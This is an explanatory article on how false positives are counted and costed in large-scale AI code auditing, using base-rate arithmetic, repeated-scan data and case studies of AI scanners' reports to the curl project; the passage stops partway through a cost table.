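# The economics of false positives in large-scale AI code auditing

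## How machines audit code and how their errors are counted

Code auditing is the search of a program's source code, the text that programmers write, for errors that an attacker could exploit. People first did this by hand and later with the help of rule-based tools. Since about 2025, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) have done much of the reading, and they do it fast. By May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used one of them to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, meaning software whose source code anyone may read and reuse, and had a list of 23,019 suspected flaws. Skilled people must then check which suspected flaws are real, and the cost of their work has not fallen as fast as the cost of scanning. A scan's value to those who defend the software therefore depends on how often its reports are right, how many flaws it misses, and how much the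 checking costs.

A bug is any error in a program, whether or not it affects security. Engineers at Google once fixed 31 copies of a bug in a line of Java meant to mix the two halves of a 64-bit number. The line received 32-bit numbers instead, so the arithmetic cancelled out and the numbers had no effect on the result. The programs still ran, a little worse than intended, and an attacker would probably gain nothing from the bug.

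A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm within the software's intended conditions of use. For example, a web page might test whether a computer is online by pasting the address a visitor types into an operating-system command, `ping`, and running it. If a visitor types an address followed by a second command, the server runs both. Security engineers call this command injection. The same code would not be a vulnerability in a script that only the server's owner can start, because it would give the owner no new power.

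### Three ways to search

Static analysis uses rules or models to look for flaws in source code without running the program. A rule for command injection marks where outside text enters (the sources) and the functions that run commands (the sinks), then looks for a route between them on which nothing cleans the text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that experts have to write these rules by hand, so a tool such as CodeQL or Semgrep finds little beyond the kinds of flaw its rules cover. Even good rules produce errors. *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments*, a paper from CodeSecure, which sells such tools, attributes these errors to the simplified model of the program that the tool queries, which is almost never exact. The number of paths through a procedure grows exponentially with the number of conditions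 in it, so practical tools lump paths together. Some code may also be in a library whose source the tool cannot read. As a result, the model omits some real flaws and includes others that don't exist in the program.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. Its evidence is stronger because the misbehaviour has actually occurred, and the input that caused it serves as a reproducer, which anyone can run to see the flaw again. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) name two conditions for success in *The History Is the Detector*: the inputs must reach the flawed code, and the failure must be recognisable. Memory-handling errors often meet the second condition because they crash the program or trigger a checking tool. The flaw in the `ping` page would not, because a server running an attacker's command looks from outside as if it is working normally.

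An AI auditor is a large language model, usually working as an agent with tools, that reads code and reports suspected vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which opened files, ran ordinary text searches for functions that looked relevant, and reasoned about what they found. Such agents need no ready-made rules and can identify functions specific to one project. But Wu and colleagues note that an agent auditing a whole project has a very large space to search and little guidance about where to focus.

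Language models also make a characteristic mistake, which is to report code that looks vulnerable but isn't. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude each scan a small web program five times. The program contained the `ping` flaw described above, and all 25 scans reported it. All 25 also reported a SQL injection, in which a visitor's text alters a database command, but the function in question only printed the text and returned an empty list, and there was no database.

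### From alert to installed update

An alert is one report of a suspected flaw by any tool. Suppose an AI auditor raises one about a `ping` page in an open-source project. The alert is only a candidate until triage, when someone decides whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. In Anthropic's programme, six outside security firms do much of this work, reproducing each problem, judging its severity and writing a report. The report goes to a maintainer, a person responsible for the project and often unpaid. The maintainer may agree, ask questions, or reply that nobody should expose that page to strangers. If the maintainer agrees, a patch follows, then a new release.

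After a flaw is fixed, it remains on every machine that still runs the old version. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. An alert therefore protects a user only when that user installs the update, which happens after several steps involving several people.

The stages differ greatly in size. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates for the year to 2 November 2026, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without a firm's review, and had patched 629. Patches take time, so the number patched will lag behind the other figures for a while. Even so, Anthropic says that human triage, rather than finding candidates, limits the rate.

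### Four measures from one table

Evaluators count a tool's errors by dividing the code into units, such as functions, and recording whether each unit contains a vulnerability and whether the tool flags it. Units without a vulnerability are called "sound" here. For example, an imaginary project might have 20,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a tool might catch 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flag 1% of the sound ones.

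| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the function | 16 (true positives) | about 200 (false positives) | 216 |
| Tool stays silent | 4 (false negatives) | 19,780 (true negatives) | 19,784 |
| Total | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound units that it flags, 200 of 19,980, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that identify real flaws, 16 of 216, or 7.4%. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are false, 200 of 216, or 92.6%. The base rate is the share of all units that contain a flaw, 20 of 20,000, or 0.1%.

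The tool in the table thus has a false positive rate of 1% and a false discovery rate of nearly 93%. Much of the literature calls both quantities the "false positive rate", which has confused many readers. Anthropic's dashboard shows a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as the share of firm-reviewed findings that proved real. That is precision, whereas in statistics "true positive rate" normally means recall. The figure doesn't measure how many flaws Claude missed, and it covers only the reviewed candidates, among which Anthropic gives priority to the severe ones. There is also disagreement about what makes a finding "real". Google, for example, counts any alert on which a developer takes no useful action as an "effective false positive", even if the alert is technically correct.

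No single measure is enough to describe a tool. CodeSecure gives the examples of a program that prints "There is a defect on every line of your program", which has perfect recall, and one that always finds nothing, which never raises a false alarm. *AEGIS* (2026) includes a similar benchmark result. On a test with 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones, a tool that flags everything gets 100% recall and a respectable-looking 50% precision, even though its false positive rate is 100%.

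### Why nobody knows the recall on real code

People can calculate precision from the top row of the table alone, once they have triaged the 216 alerts or a fair sample of them. Recall also requires the number of false negatives, which are flaws that nobody knows about.

The obvious way to look for missed flaws is to read some of the code that the tool didn't flag. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of the servers that connect AI models to outside tools, describes a review of 120 files without alerts, 2 of which contained a real problem. This gives a miss rate per file, but the paper notes that recall over the whole population can't be calculated because nobody knows the true number of problems in it. In the imaginary project, such a check would be impractical. Only 4 of the 19,784 functions without alerts contain a flaw, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 5,000 functions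 to expect to encounter one, and would then have to recognize it.

Researchers therefore measure recall against flaws that somebody has already found. Wu and colleagues tested systems on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices. The notes for the next three releases listed 68 vulnerabilities, 64 of which could be located in the old code. The best single system reported 33 of the 64, or 52%, and every system in the comparison missed 21. Li and colleagues also assembled a set of 265 known vulnerabilities. For 24 live projects, they estimated only the false discovery rate rather than recall, because nobody knew whether those projects contained vulnerabilities.

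A recall figure of this kind covers only the flaws that people have found. If the undiscovered ones are harder to find, as they probably are, the figure is too high for the code as a whole. It may also be inflated because some published flaws were in the language model's training data. Measured precision can be too low, because an alert that matches nothing on the list may still be correct. Tal and colleagues used the findings of Snyk's own static analyser as their reference list. In one to-do application, all 25 model scans reported a SQL injection that was not on the list, and the team concluded that Snyk's product had probably missed it.

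### The base rate decides

The 7.4% in the table surprises most people who first see it, given a tool that catches four flaws in five and wrongly flags only one sound function in a hundred. It follows from the rarity of flaws. Let N be the number of units, b the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. There are b·N vulnerable units, and the tool flags r·b·N of them. There are (1 − b)·N sound units, and the tool flags f·(1 − b)·N of those. Precision is the first number of flagged units divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

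precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Dividing the true alerts by the false ones gives a form that is easier to do in one's head:

true alerts / false alerts = (r / f) × (b / (1 − b))

The ratio r/f measures the tool's performance, while b/(1 − b) depends on the code. In the example, the tool is 80 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a sound one, which is good by most standards. But there are 999 sound functions for every vulnerable one, so the ratio of true to false alerts is 80/999, or about one true alert for every 12.5 false ones.

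Here, cutting false positives would raise precision more than improving recall would. Perfect recall alone would give 20 true alerts among 220, raising precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 13.8%. To reach 50%, false alerts would have to fall to 16, the same number as the true ones. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.08%, or one mistake in roughly 1,250 sound functions.

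In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about security alarms. An intrusion detection system watches a network or computers' activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Axelsson supposed a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two attempted intrusions a day that leave traces in ten records each. The base rate is 20 in a million. If the system detects every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are genuine. Lowering the detection rate to a more plausible 70% reduces that share only to 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, the share is about 2%, by which time, in Axelsson's words, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

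The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore the base rate when reasoning about such cases. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not by its ability to recognise attacks. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rates for attacks were guesses, but the conclusion holds as long as attacks are rare, even if the guesses are far off.

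The same arithmetic makes many published precision figures useless for planning a scan. Test sets often contain as many vulnerable samples as sound ones. *SAGA* (2026) gives an example in which a tool flags 9 of 10 vulnerable locations and 2 of 10 sound ones, for a precision of 82%. If the test has 90 sound locations instead of 10, the same tool flags 18 of them, and precision drops to 33%. Even in the second test, the base rate is 10%, a hundred times that of the imaginary project.

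The false positive rate depends on the unit of code being counted. Two hundred false alerts in 20,000 functions is a rate of 1%, but if each function has 25 lines, the same alerts come to 0.04% of lines, though the tool is no more accurate. Axelsson raised this problem for log records, and it is worse for code because a function is often hard to judge alone. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites earlier work that found, by manual inspection, that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. It also cites work that found between 20% and 71% of the labels in common datasets inaccurate. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) does not give functions a yes-or-no verdict for this reason. It measures recall over known vulnerabilities together with "overhead", the average number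 of findings that someone must examine before confirming one of them. For the imaginary project, the comparable figure is 216 alerts for 16 flaws, or 13.5 alerts per flaw, which can be calculated without counting sound units.

### Repeated scans

A conventional static analyser gives the same results each time it examines the same code, but a language model's results vary. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three scans of the same web plugins. According to *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run recovers about 68% to 91% of the confirmed findings that the same model produces in two runs. Repeated scans can therefore find more vulnerabilities, but auditors then have to decide how to treat alerts that appear in only some of them.

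One can pool the scans and keep every alert, or keep only the alerts on which the scans agree. If the errors of each scan were independent, the imaginary project would come out like this:

| What one keeps | Real flaws reported (of 20) | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 16 | 200 | 7.4% |
| Anything from either of two scans | 19.2 | 398 | 4.6% |
| Anything from any of five scans | 20.0 | 979 | 2.0% |
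| Only what two scans both report | 12.8 | 2 | 86% |

Pooling the alerts from repeated scans soon stops turning up new flaws, but each scan adds almost 200 more false alerts. Keeping only the alerts that the scans agree on looks like a good tradeoff, because it removes 99% of the false alerts and a fifth of the real flaws.

Real scans are less independent than that, as data from Tal and colleagues show. Across the five Claude configurations, the pooled list from five identical scans held 158 findings that matched the reference list and 161 that did not. Keeping only the findings that recurred in all five scans left 134 matching and 22 others, which raised the matching share from about half to 86% but lost 24 matching findings. The reference list is Snyk's own, so some of the discarded findings may be correct. The 22 unmatched findings that recurred in every scan are the reason not to treat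 agreement as proof. The imaginary database query also turned up in every scan, because whatever misled the model was still there each time.

Wu and colleagues looked at pooling more closely by scanning Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same small model. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243 different findings, 56 of which appeared in all ten scans. The second scan added 32 findings on average and the third 18. To measure recall, the team used 21 vulnerabilities that became public after the version they scanned. A typical single scan reported one of them, and the ten together reported four. Pooling therefore gave four times the recall for less than twice the alerts, which is better than the table above would suggest, but the numbers are very small and the team did not test the extra findings by running the program. More scans could not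 have found 16 of the 21 vulnerabilities, because the rule-based stages before the model had either not listed them or discarded them.

Pooling different models or agents raises the same choice of how many must flag a piece of code before it counts as vulnerable. *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) combined four models. Counting code as vulnerable when any of the four flagged it gave 42% recall and 16% precision, while requiring all four to flag it missed most vulnerabilities. Majority voting did better than either rule.

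Rajan (2026), in *MultiVer*, built a system of four agents with different specialities. When one agent's objection was enough to flag a function, recall was 82.7% and the false positive rate was 85.0%. A weighted vote lowered them to 37.7% and 35.3%. Rajan considers the high recall the better trade-off for security audits, since a missed flaw may lead to a breach and a false alert takes only review time. But r/f, the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, is close to 1 under both rules, so an alert would hardly change the odds that a function is vulnerable. Flagging about five in six functions at random, or about one in three, would give similar rates, and the weighted vote did not make the system better at telling vulnerable functions from sound ones. The false positive rate on ordinary code should be much lower, because the sound samples in Rajan's test were repaired versions of the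 vulnerable ones, often different by a single check.

### Scanning code that is already clean

Fixing the flaws found in one audit lowers the precision of the next. Suppose the maintainers of the imaginary project fix all 16 reported flaws and the tool scans the code again. Four vulnerable functions remain in 20,000, a base rate of 0.02%. If recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, the scan yields about 3 real flaws among 203 alerts, and precision falls from 7.4% to 1.6%. Recall would probably fall too, because the tool has already missed these four flaws once. A deterministic analyser would miss all four again and raise the same 200 false alerts. The project can keep a list of dismissed alerts and hide them in later scans, but a new tool would raise false alerts of its own, and the easy flaws would already be fixed.

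Assuming an unchanged false positive rate may be too pessimistic, because well-kept code can give a tool fewer chances to raise false alarms. When Wu and colleagues ran their system over FreeBSD, an operating system, it flagged 2,189 of 76,843 candidate places, or one in 35. In OpenSSH, a remote-login program that experts have audited heavily for years, it flagged one place out of 3,441, and the team had not yet confirmed that one by running the program. A false positive rate measured on one project is therefore a weak guide to the next. The rate can also be high for reasons that have little to do with code quality. On the multimedia toolkit gpac, Li and colleagues got 6,345 warnings of one kind from CodeQL. Of these, 4,827 arose because the project's programmers, by convention, leave out a check on values that their own functions guarantee to be valid.

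## What counts as a false positive

The 4,827 needless warnings that CodeQL raised on gpac correctly reported missing checks. They were false positives only because the missing checks did no harm. The calculation for the imaginary project doesn't account for such cases, since it sorts every alert into right or wrong. Real triage uses more than two categories, and the choice of which ones to call "false" can change the measured precision of a single list of alerts from 91% to 11%.

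The list went to the maintainers of curl, an open-source program and code library that moves data over networks and has about thirty billion installations. They publish every vulnerability report they have handled, valid or not, so outsiders can see how they judge each one.

### Six kinds of disputed alert

The least controversial false positives are alerts about behaviour that doesn't occur, such as Claude's report of an SQL injection in a program without a database. Asking for a reproducer exposes most of them.

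Other alerts correctly describe behaviour that the project intends or warns about in its documentation. When curl prints downloaded text to a terminal, the text can contain control codes that move the cursor or change colours, and a hostile server could use them to mislead the reader. Under curl's vulnerability disclosure policy, this is intended behaviour. The maintainers also guarantee security only for applications that use the library as documented.

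An alert may also identify a real bug that has no practical consequence for security. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes a bug in how curl checks a server's name against its certificate, the file that proves the server's identity. Certificates can contain wildcards such as `*.example.com`, and curl wrongly accepted that one for the name `.example.com`, with nothing before the first dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such a name, so an attack would work only if the user's machine had a hand-made entry for it and the attacker controlled the server at that address. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to give it a CVE number, the identifier for a flaw in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE agreed with curl that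 the bug wasn't a vulnerability.

Some real bugs fall outside a project's threat model, which states the attackers and inputs the project aims to withstand. curl trusts its own command line and configuration files, on the grounds that an attacker who can choose a user's curl command could just as easily have the user run something worse. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used it to audit curl. *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*, the audit log that Stenberg posted under his GitHub account name (bagder, 2026), describes a 150,000-line configuration file that crashes the program. Mythos reproduced the crash but classified it as outside curl's threat model. The same bug would be a vulnerability in a web service that accepted such files from strangers.

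An alert can be correct but redundant because somebody has already reported or fixed the flaw. For example, the Mythos log includes a finding that curl may reuse an open connection over SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, for a second transfer without checking that both transfers have the same requirements for the server's identity. *Bypassing Strict SSH Server Verification via Connection Pool Reuse in libcurl* (2026), by whitehat411, had already described this gap and became public five weeks before the Mythos scan. A duplicate should count as a success when measuring how well a model reads code, but it still gives maintainers one more report to read. Anthropic includes duplicates in the "true positive rate" on its dashboard, along with findings that maintainers have decided not to fix.

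Finally, an alert can identify a real flaw but misjudge its severity, which is hard to check because competent judges disagree about it. STARTTLS is a command that turns a plain connection, such as one to a mail server, into an encrypted one. Until June 2026, curl could reuse such a connection for a new transfer that required stricter checks on the server. curl's advisory, *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026), rated the flaw low, the lowest of four levels. The Linux distributor Red Hat, in *CVE-2026-8286*, rated it "Important" and scored it 8.1 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale built from fixed questions about the attack. Another distributor, Debian, in *CVE-2026-8286*, called it a "Minor issue" and postponed the fix in two older releases. The ratings differ partly because they use different scales. curl's maintainers reject CVSS and consider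 how rarely people use the options involved, while Red Hat's score treats the attack as low in complexity. An AI auditor that rated this flaw "high" would have overrated it by curl's standard but been about right by Red Hat's.

### Google's effective false positive

Google avoids most of these distinctions by classifying alerts according to how developers respond to them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes the company's practice as of January 2018, defines an effective false positive as an alert on which developers took no positive action after seeing it. Oddly, this means a wrong alert isn't an effective false positive if the developer changes the code anyway to make it easier to read, but an alert that identifies a real fault is one if the developer doesn't understand it and moves on.

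Google saw the second case about once a week with a check on a function that inserts values into a text template. The function accepts only one kind of placeholder, `%s`. Programmers who used other kinds would see that they had as many placeholders as values and mistakenly complain that the check was wrong. The team then changed the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`, and the complaints stopped, though the check was no more accurate than before.

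This definition is practical because nobody has to decide whether each alert is technically correct. Google shows programmers alerts during code review, each with a "Please fix" and a "Not useful" button. In early 2018 the tools received more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and 250 "Not useful" clicks a day. If a tool's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the team switches it off until its author improves it. The click count leaves out programmers who ignore an alert without clicking anything, so it only approximates the definition.

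A warning can be true without being useful. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of the warnings (44%), but only 640 of the warnings (16%) led to a fix. Precision was therefore 44% if a warning had to be worth reporting and 16% if it had to be worth fixing.

The timing of an alert also changes how people judge it. Google surveyed developers who had met a problem as a build error and others who had received a patch for the same problem in code already in the company's repository. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, compared with 21% for the second group. The article attributes the difference to a survivor effect, since testing and review have usually caught the errors that matter by the time code reaches the repository. An AI auditor reading a mature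 project is almost always examining code already in the repository, so maintainers will probably find many of its correct alerts unimportant.

For security, this definition is weak because a flaw's status depends on the reader's attention. If the owner of the `ping` page ignores an alert about command injection, the alert becomes an effective false positive, even though strangers can still run commands on the server. A tool's owner can reasonably use the measure to decide which alerts to keep showing to developers. But it is a poor guide to how many dangerous flaws the tool has found, especially when developers are too busy to read carefully.

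### Forty-five reports to curl

Anthropic's OSS Scanner examines open-source projects that sign up for it. A curl maintainer enrolled the project at the end of October 2026, and on 5 November an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The reports came with reproducers and, in many cases, suggested patches. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that over the following days the maintainers confirmed 5 vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 of the other findings to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, 3 not to be bugs, and 1 to be completely wrong.

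The precision of this list depends on what one asks of an alert:

| What an alert must do to count as correct | Alerts out of 45 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a vulnerability and rate its severity as curl does | 4 | 9% |
| Identify a vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Identify a problem that the maintainers had dealt with when Stenberg wrote | about 30 | about 67% |
| Identify any real problem | 41 | 91% |
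| Describe the program's behaviour accurately | 41 to 44 | 91% to 98% |

The third row is close to Google's measure, and its figure will rise because the maintainers were still working through eleven of the bugs. The last row gives a range because the three findings that were "not even bugs" may have been accurate descriptions of intended behaviour.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that bugs were labeled as vulnerabilities far too readily. In this batch, 36 of the 45 findings (80%) turned out to be "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, and 44 of the 45 findings were rated low. Some of the 36 would probably have received CVE numbers a year earlier, but nobody has reassessed them under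 the old standard.

The standard is stricter because each CVE number leads security teams around the world to check and update their copies of curl, and Stenberg doubts that this effort protects anyone when the flaw needs a combination of options that no real application uses. He writes that AI models often produce such combinations. The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter can appeal, and someone else might then assign the CVE number, so they still have to assess each report. The 11% therefore reflects both the scanner's accuracy and the maintainers' policy on which flaws deserve a CVE number.

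The one finding that was completely wrong deserves more weight than its 2% share. It presented curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. An ordinary false alert wastes the reader's time, but this one could have harmed users if a maintainer had accepted the patch. Google's measure would then have counted the alert as a success, because an accepted patch looks like positive action.

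A serious flaw can also be counted as a false positive. In September 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff, using OSS Scanner, reported a flaw that let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it with curl. The attack would be very hard to carry out, but Stenberg calls the flaw one of the worst in curl for a long time, and the maintainers rated it high severity. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Two months earlier, they had taken all of July off from vulnerability reports. If the same report had arrived then, it would have been an effective false positive until they came back.

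That September report isn't among the 45. Adding it would raise the precision for vulnerabilities only from 5 in 45 to 6 in 46, or 13%, because precision gives every alert the same weight. Yet the report was probably worth more to curl's users than the other five confirmed findings together. The 45 also exclude 23 findings in the same email that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers hadn't yet examined.

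### Five "confirmed" findings that became one

The Mythos scan of May 2026 covered about 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five findings as confirmed security vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent some hours on them and confirmed one, the STARTTLS flaw. They judged another to be just a bug and the other three to be false positives, because curl's API documentation already described the shortcomings. Precision was therefore 20% if only vulnerabilities count and 40% if any real problem does. The scan also listed about twenty findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Mythos was much better at identifying what the code did than at judging whether it mattered for security.

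Every finding the model reported had to meet a written standard headed "no false positives". The dangerous value had to come from outside the program, and it had to be one that no earlier check would stop and that the data's type did not rule out. The code had to be reachable in a normal build, and the report had to name a concrete consequence. All five tests concern how the program behaves, not what its developers had promised, so a finding could pass them all and still describe a limitation already stated in curl's manual.

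Stenberg doesn't identify the three documented cases, but the first finding in the log shows how this can happen. An application can give curl a list of revoked certificates to apply when it connects through a proxy (an intermediate server). curl can be built with different encryption libraries, and with some of them it accepts the list but ignores it without reporting an error. The matching option for direct connections does return an error. Mythos classified this as a low-severity vulnerability because the application's author would believe that curl was rejecting revoked certificates. Yet elsewhere in the log, Mythos had noted that the manual restricts the option to the libraries where it works. Mythos had compared the documentation with the code to look for disagreements, and the two agreed on this option.

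Whether such a finding is false depends on whose software is under audit. Curl's maintainers consider an application to be misusing the library if it relies on an option outside its documented limits. Someone auditing that application would call the same alert a true positive, because its certificate check does nothing. The maintainers' rule is reasonable for a library, since they can't be responsible for every way programmers might misread the manual, but applications whose programmers haven't read it remain at risk.

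Demonstrating a finding by running code didn't separate vulnerabilities from other findings either. Mythos did this for two of the five, the revocation-list problem and another in which a second user's transfer went out over the first user's SSH session, but neither became a curl vulnerability. The STARTTLS flaw did become one, although Mythos had based it on reading the source code alone and put it fourth in its recommended order of disclosure. A reproducer can show that a behaviour occurs, but not that it violates a security guarantee.

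### Reading a published precision figure

Anyone who meets a published precision figure should ask who judged the alerts, against which definition, and on which subset of the tool's output.

Whether a finding counts as a false positive depends partly on who judges it. Maintainers have to write the fix and the advisory, so they have reason to set a high bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Researchers gain credit from a CVE number and vendors from a high success rate, so both have reason to set a low one. They can disagree in good faith, as the three ratings of the STARTTLS flaw show. The definition of a false positive matters most for AI auditors, whose mistakes on curl were mainly about whether a bug was a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at telling the two apart.

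A measured false positive rate depends on which code was scanned as well as which alerts were checked. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl before Mythos scanned it, so the base rate predicts a low yield. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that experts disagreed about the result. Stenberg took it as evidence that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, while others thought it reflected curl's unusually strong security. A single project can't settle that. The choice of denominator also matters. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, gave curl a list of 22 issues. According to Stenberg's weekly email *Daniel's week* (12 June 2026), the maintainers were then treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. That is 5%, but the issues varied in severity, so the figure is a poor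 measure of how often the engineer was wrong.

The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard and curl's 11% were measured differently, so the gap between them is not evidence that either is wrong. Outside firms assessed the findings behind the 94.2%, which leaned towards severe candidates, and duplicates and declined findings counted as real. curl's maintainers assessed the findings behind the 11%, a single batch that Anthropic had rated almost entirely low severity, and counted only those they accepted as vulnerabilities.

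## What an alert costs and when reading it pays

Whether 11% precision is good or bad depends on the cost of reading an alert and the value of finding a real flaw. Reading nine useless alerts is worthwhile if the tenth prevents a break-in, but not if it points to a missing check that no attacker can reach. A short formula compares the cost with the value, though some of its inputs are little better than guesses.

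### Break-even precision

Let c be the cost of having someone read one alert and decide whether it is real, and let V be the value of finding one real flaw. If a share p of the alerts is real, reading an alert earns p·V on average. It costs c every time, whether the alert is right or wrong. Reading therefore pays when p·V exceeds c, or

p > c / V

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. Recall and the base rate don't appear in it because they affect the result only through p.

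Suppose that a security engineer on the imaginary project of 20,000 functions costs $75 an hour and needs half an hour per alert, so c is $37.50. If a vulnerability left in place has a 5% chance of causing a $40,000 incident, V is $2,000. Break-even precision is then 37.50/2,000, or about 1.9%, and the tool's precision of 7.4% is about four times that. Reading its 216 alerts costs $8,100 and finding the 16 real flaws is worth $32,000, so the project gains $23,900 even though nearly 93% of the alerts are false.

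Alerts can be worth reading on average even when one batch of them is not. Pooling two scans of the project gave a precision of 4.6%, which is well above break-even. But the second scan added 198 false alerts and only 3.2 of the real flaws, so the precision of its additions was 1.6%. Reading those additions costs about $7,500 and recovers $6,400. A repeat audit after the first 16 fixes has almost the same yield and also loses money. On these numbers, the team should read the whole first list and then stop.

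Researchers in security monitoring use a slightly different form of the rule. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets the threshold for passing an alert to a person at C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. With costs of 1 and 10, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The two forms agree if a false alarm costs c and a miss costs V − c, the net gain the team gave up. In the imaginary project, a miss costs about 52 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is much lower.

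### What a real flaw is worth

V has three parts. It includes the expected loss that the fix prevents and the money saved by repairing the flaw early, and the cost of the repair itself comes off the total. The CodeSecure paper on static analysis supplies example figures for all three: the 5% chance of a $40,000 incident, 4 hours of work to fix a defect early in development, and 20 hours to fix it after release. At $75 an hour the repairs cost $300 and $1,500. The break-even precision then depends on what would have happened to the flaw if nobody had read the alert:

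| Circumstances | V | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|
| Early repair now, instead of a certain late repair | $3,200 | 1.2% |
| Repair costs the same now as later | $2,000 | 1.9% |
| Early repair of a flaw that nobody would otherwise have fixed | $1,700 | 2.2% |
| Late repair of a flaw that nobody would otherwise have fixed | $500 | 7.5% |
| Repair costs the same now as later, but the chance of an incident is 1% | $400 | 9.4% |

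The imaginary tool roughly breaks even in the fourth row and is below break-even in the fifth. The fourth row describes many AI audits fairly well, since they mostly examine software that people already use.

The 1% in the last row is plausible. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, found that by the end of 2025 attackers had used only 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued under that year's CVE numbers. This share will grow, because attackers had had only months to use many of them and some attacks go unnoticed. But a flaw counts as used after a single attack anywhere, so the chance that it harms a particular organisation is lower than this share suggests.

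The $40,000 is at least as uncertain. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, collect market prices for flaws. In 2024 Crowdfense, which buys attack tools, reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones that Apple didn't know about. Pesoli and colleagues warn that such prices are for exclusive, working attacks, not ordinary bug reports. Still, a real flaw can be worth anything from nothing to several million dollars, so any single V is an average over very unequal cases.

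V is hard to estimate, but the team only needs to know whether it is more than c/p, the cost of checking per real flaw found. In the imaginary project c/p is $37.50 × 13.5, or about $506, so reading the alerts pays even if the team can't tell whether a vulnerability in its software is worth $2,000 or $20,000.

### How long checking takes

Estimates of the time per alert range from minutes to days. CodeSecure, a vendor, puts the average for a static-analysis warning at about ten minutes. Help Net Security's *91% noise* reports the same figure from another vendor, Ghost Security, in a study where 180 of 2,116 flagged issues were real.

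For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five experienced developers and reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. There, too, a reviewer needs about ten minutes per alert. But when the first reviewer dismisses an alert, a second person checks it, so a false alert takes about 20 minutes and a confirmed one about 10. In the team's data at least 76% of the alerts were false, or more than 90% counting records that the researchers had to discard. Most of the reviewing time therefore goes to false alerts.

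Reports from outsiders take much longer. A senior engineer at the software company Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report to its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. The engineer has to read the claim, compare it with what the product is meant to do, score its severity, and often set up a copy of the product to test it. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives "hours to days per issue" for curl.

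At $75 an hour and with V at $2,000, these times lead to very different thresholds:

| Source of the estimate | Time per alert | Cost | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSecure | 10 minutes | $12.50 | 0.6% |
| Du and colleagues, two rounds | 20 minutes | $25 | 1.3% |
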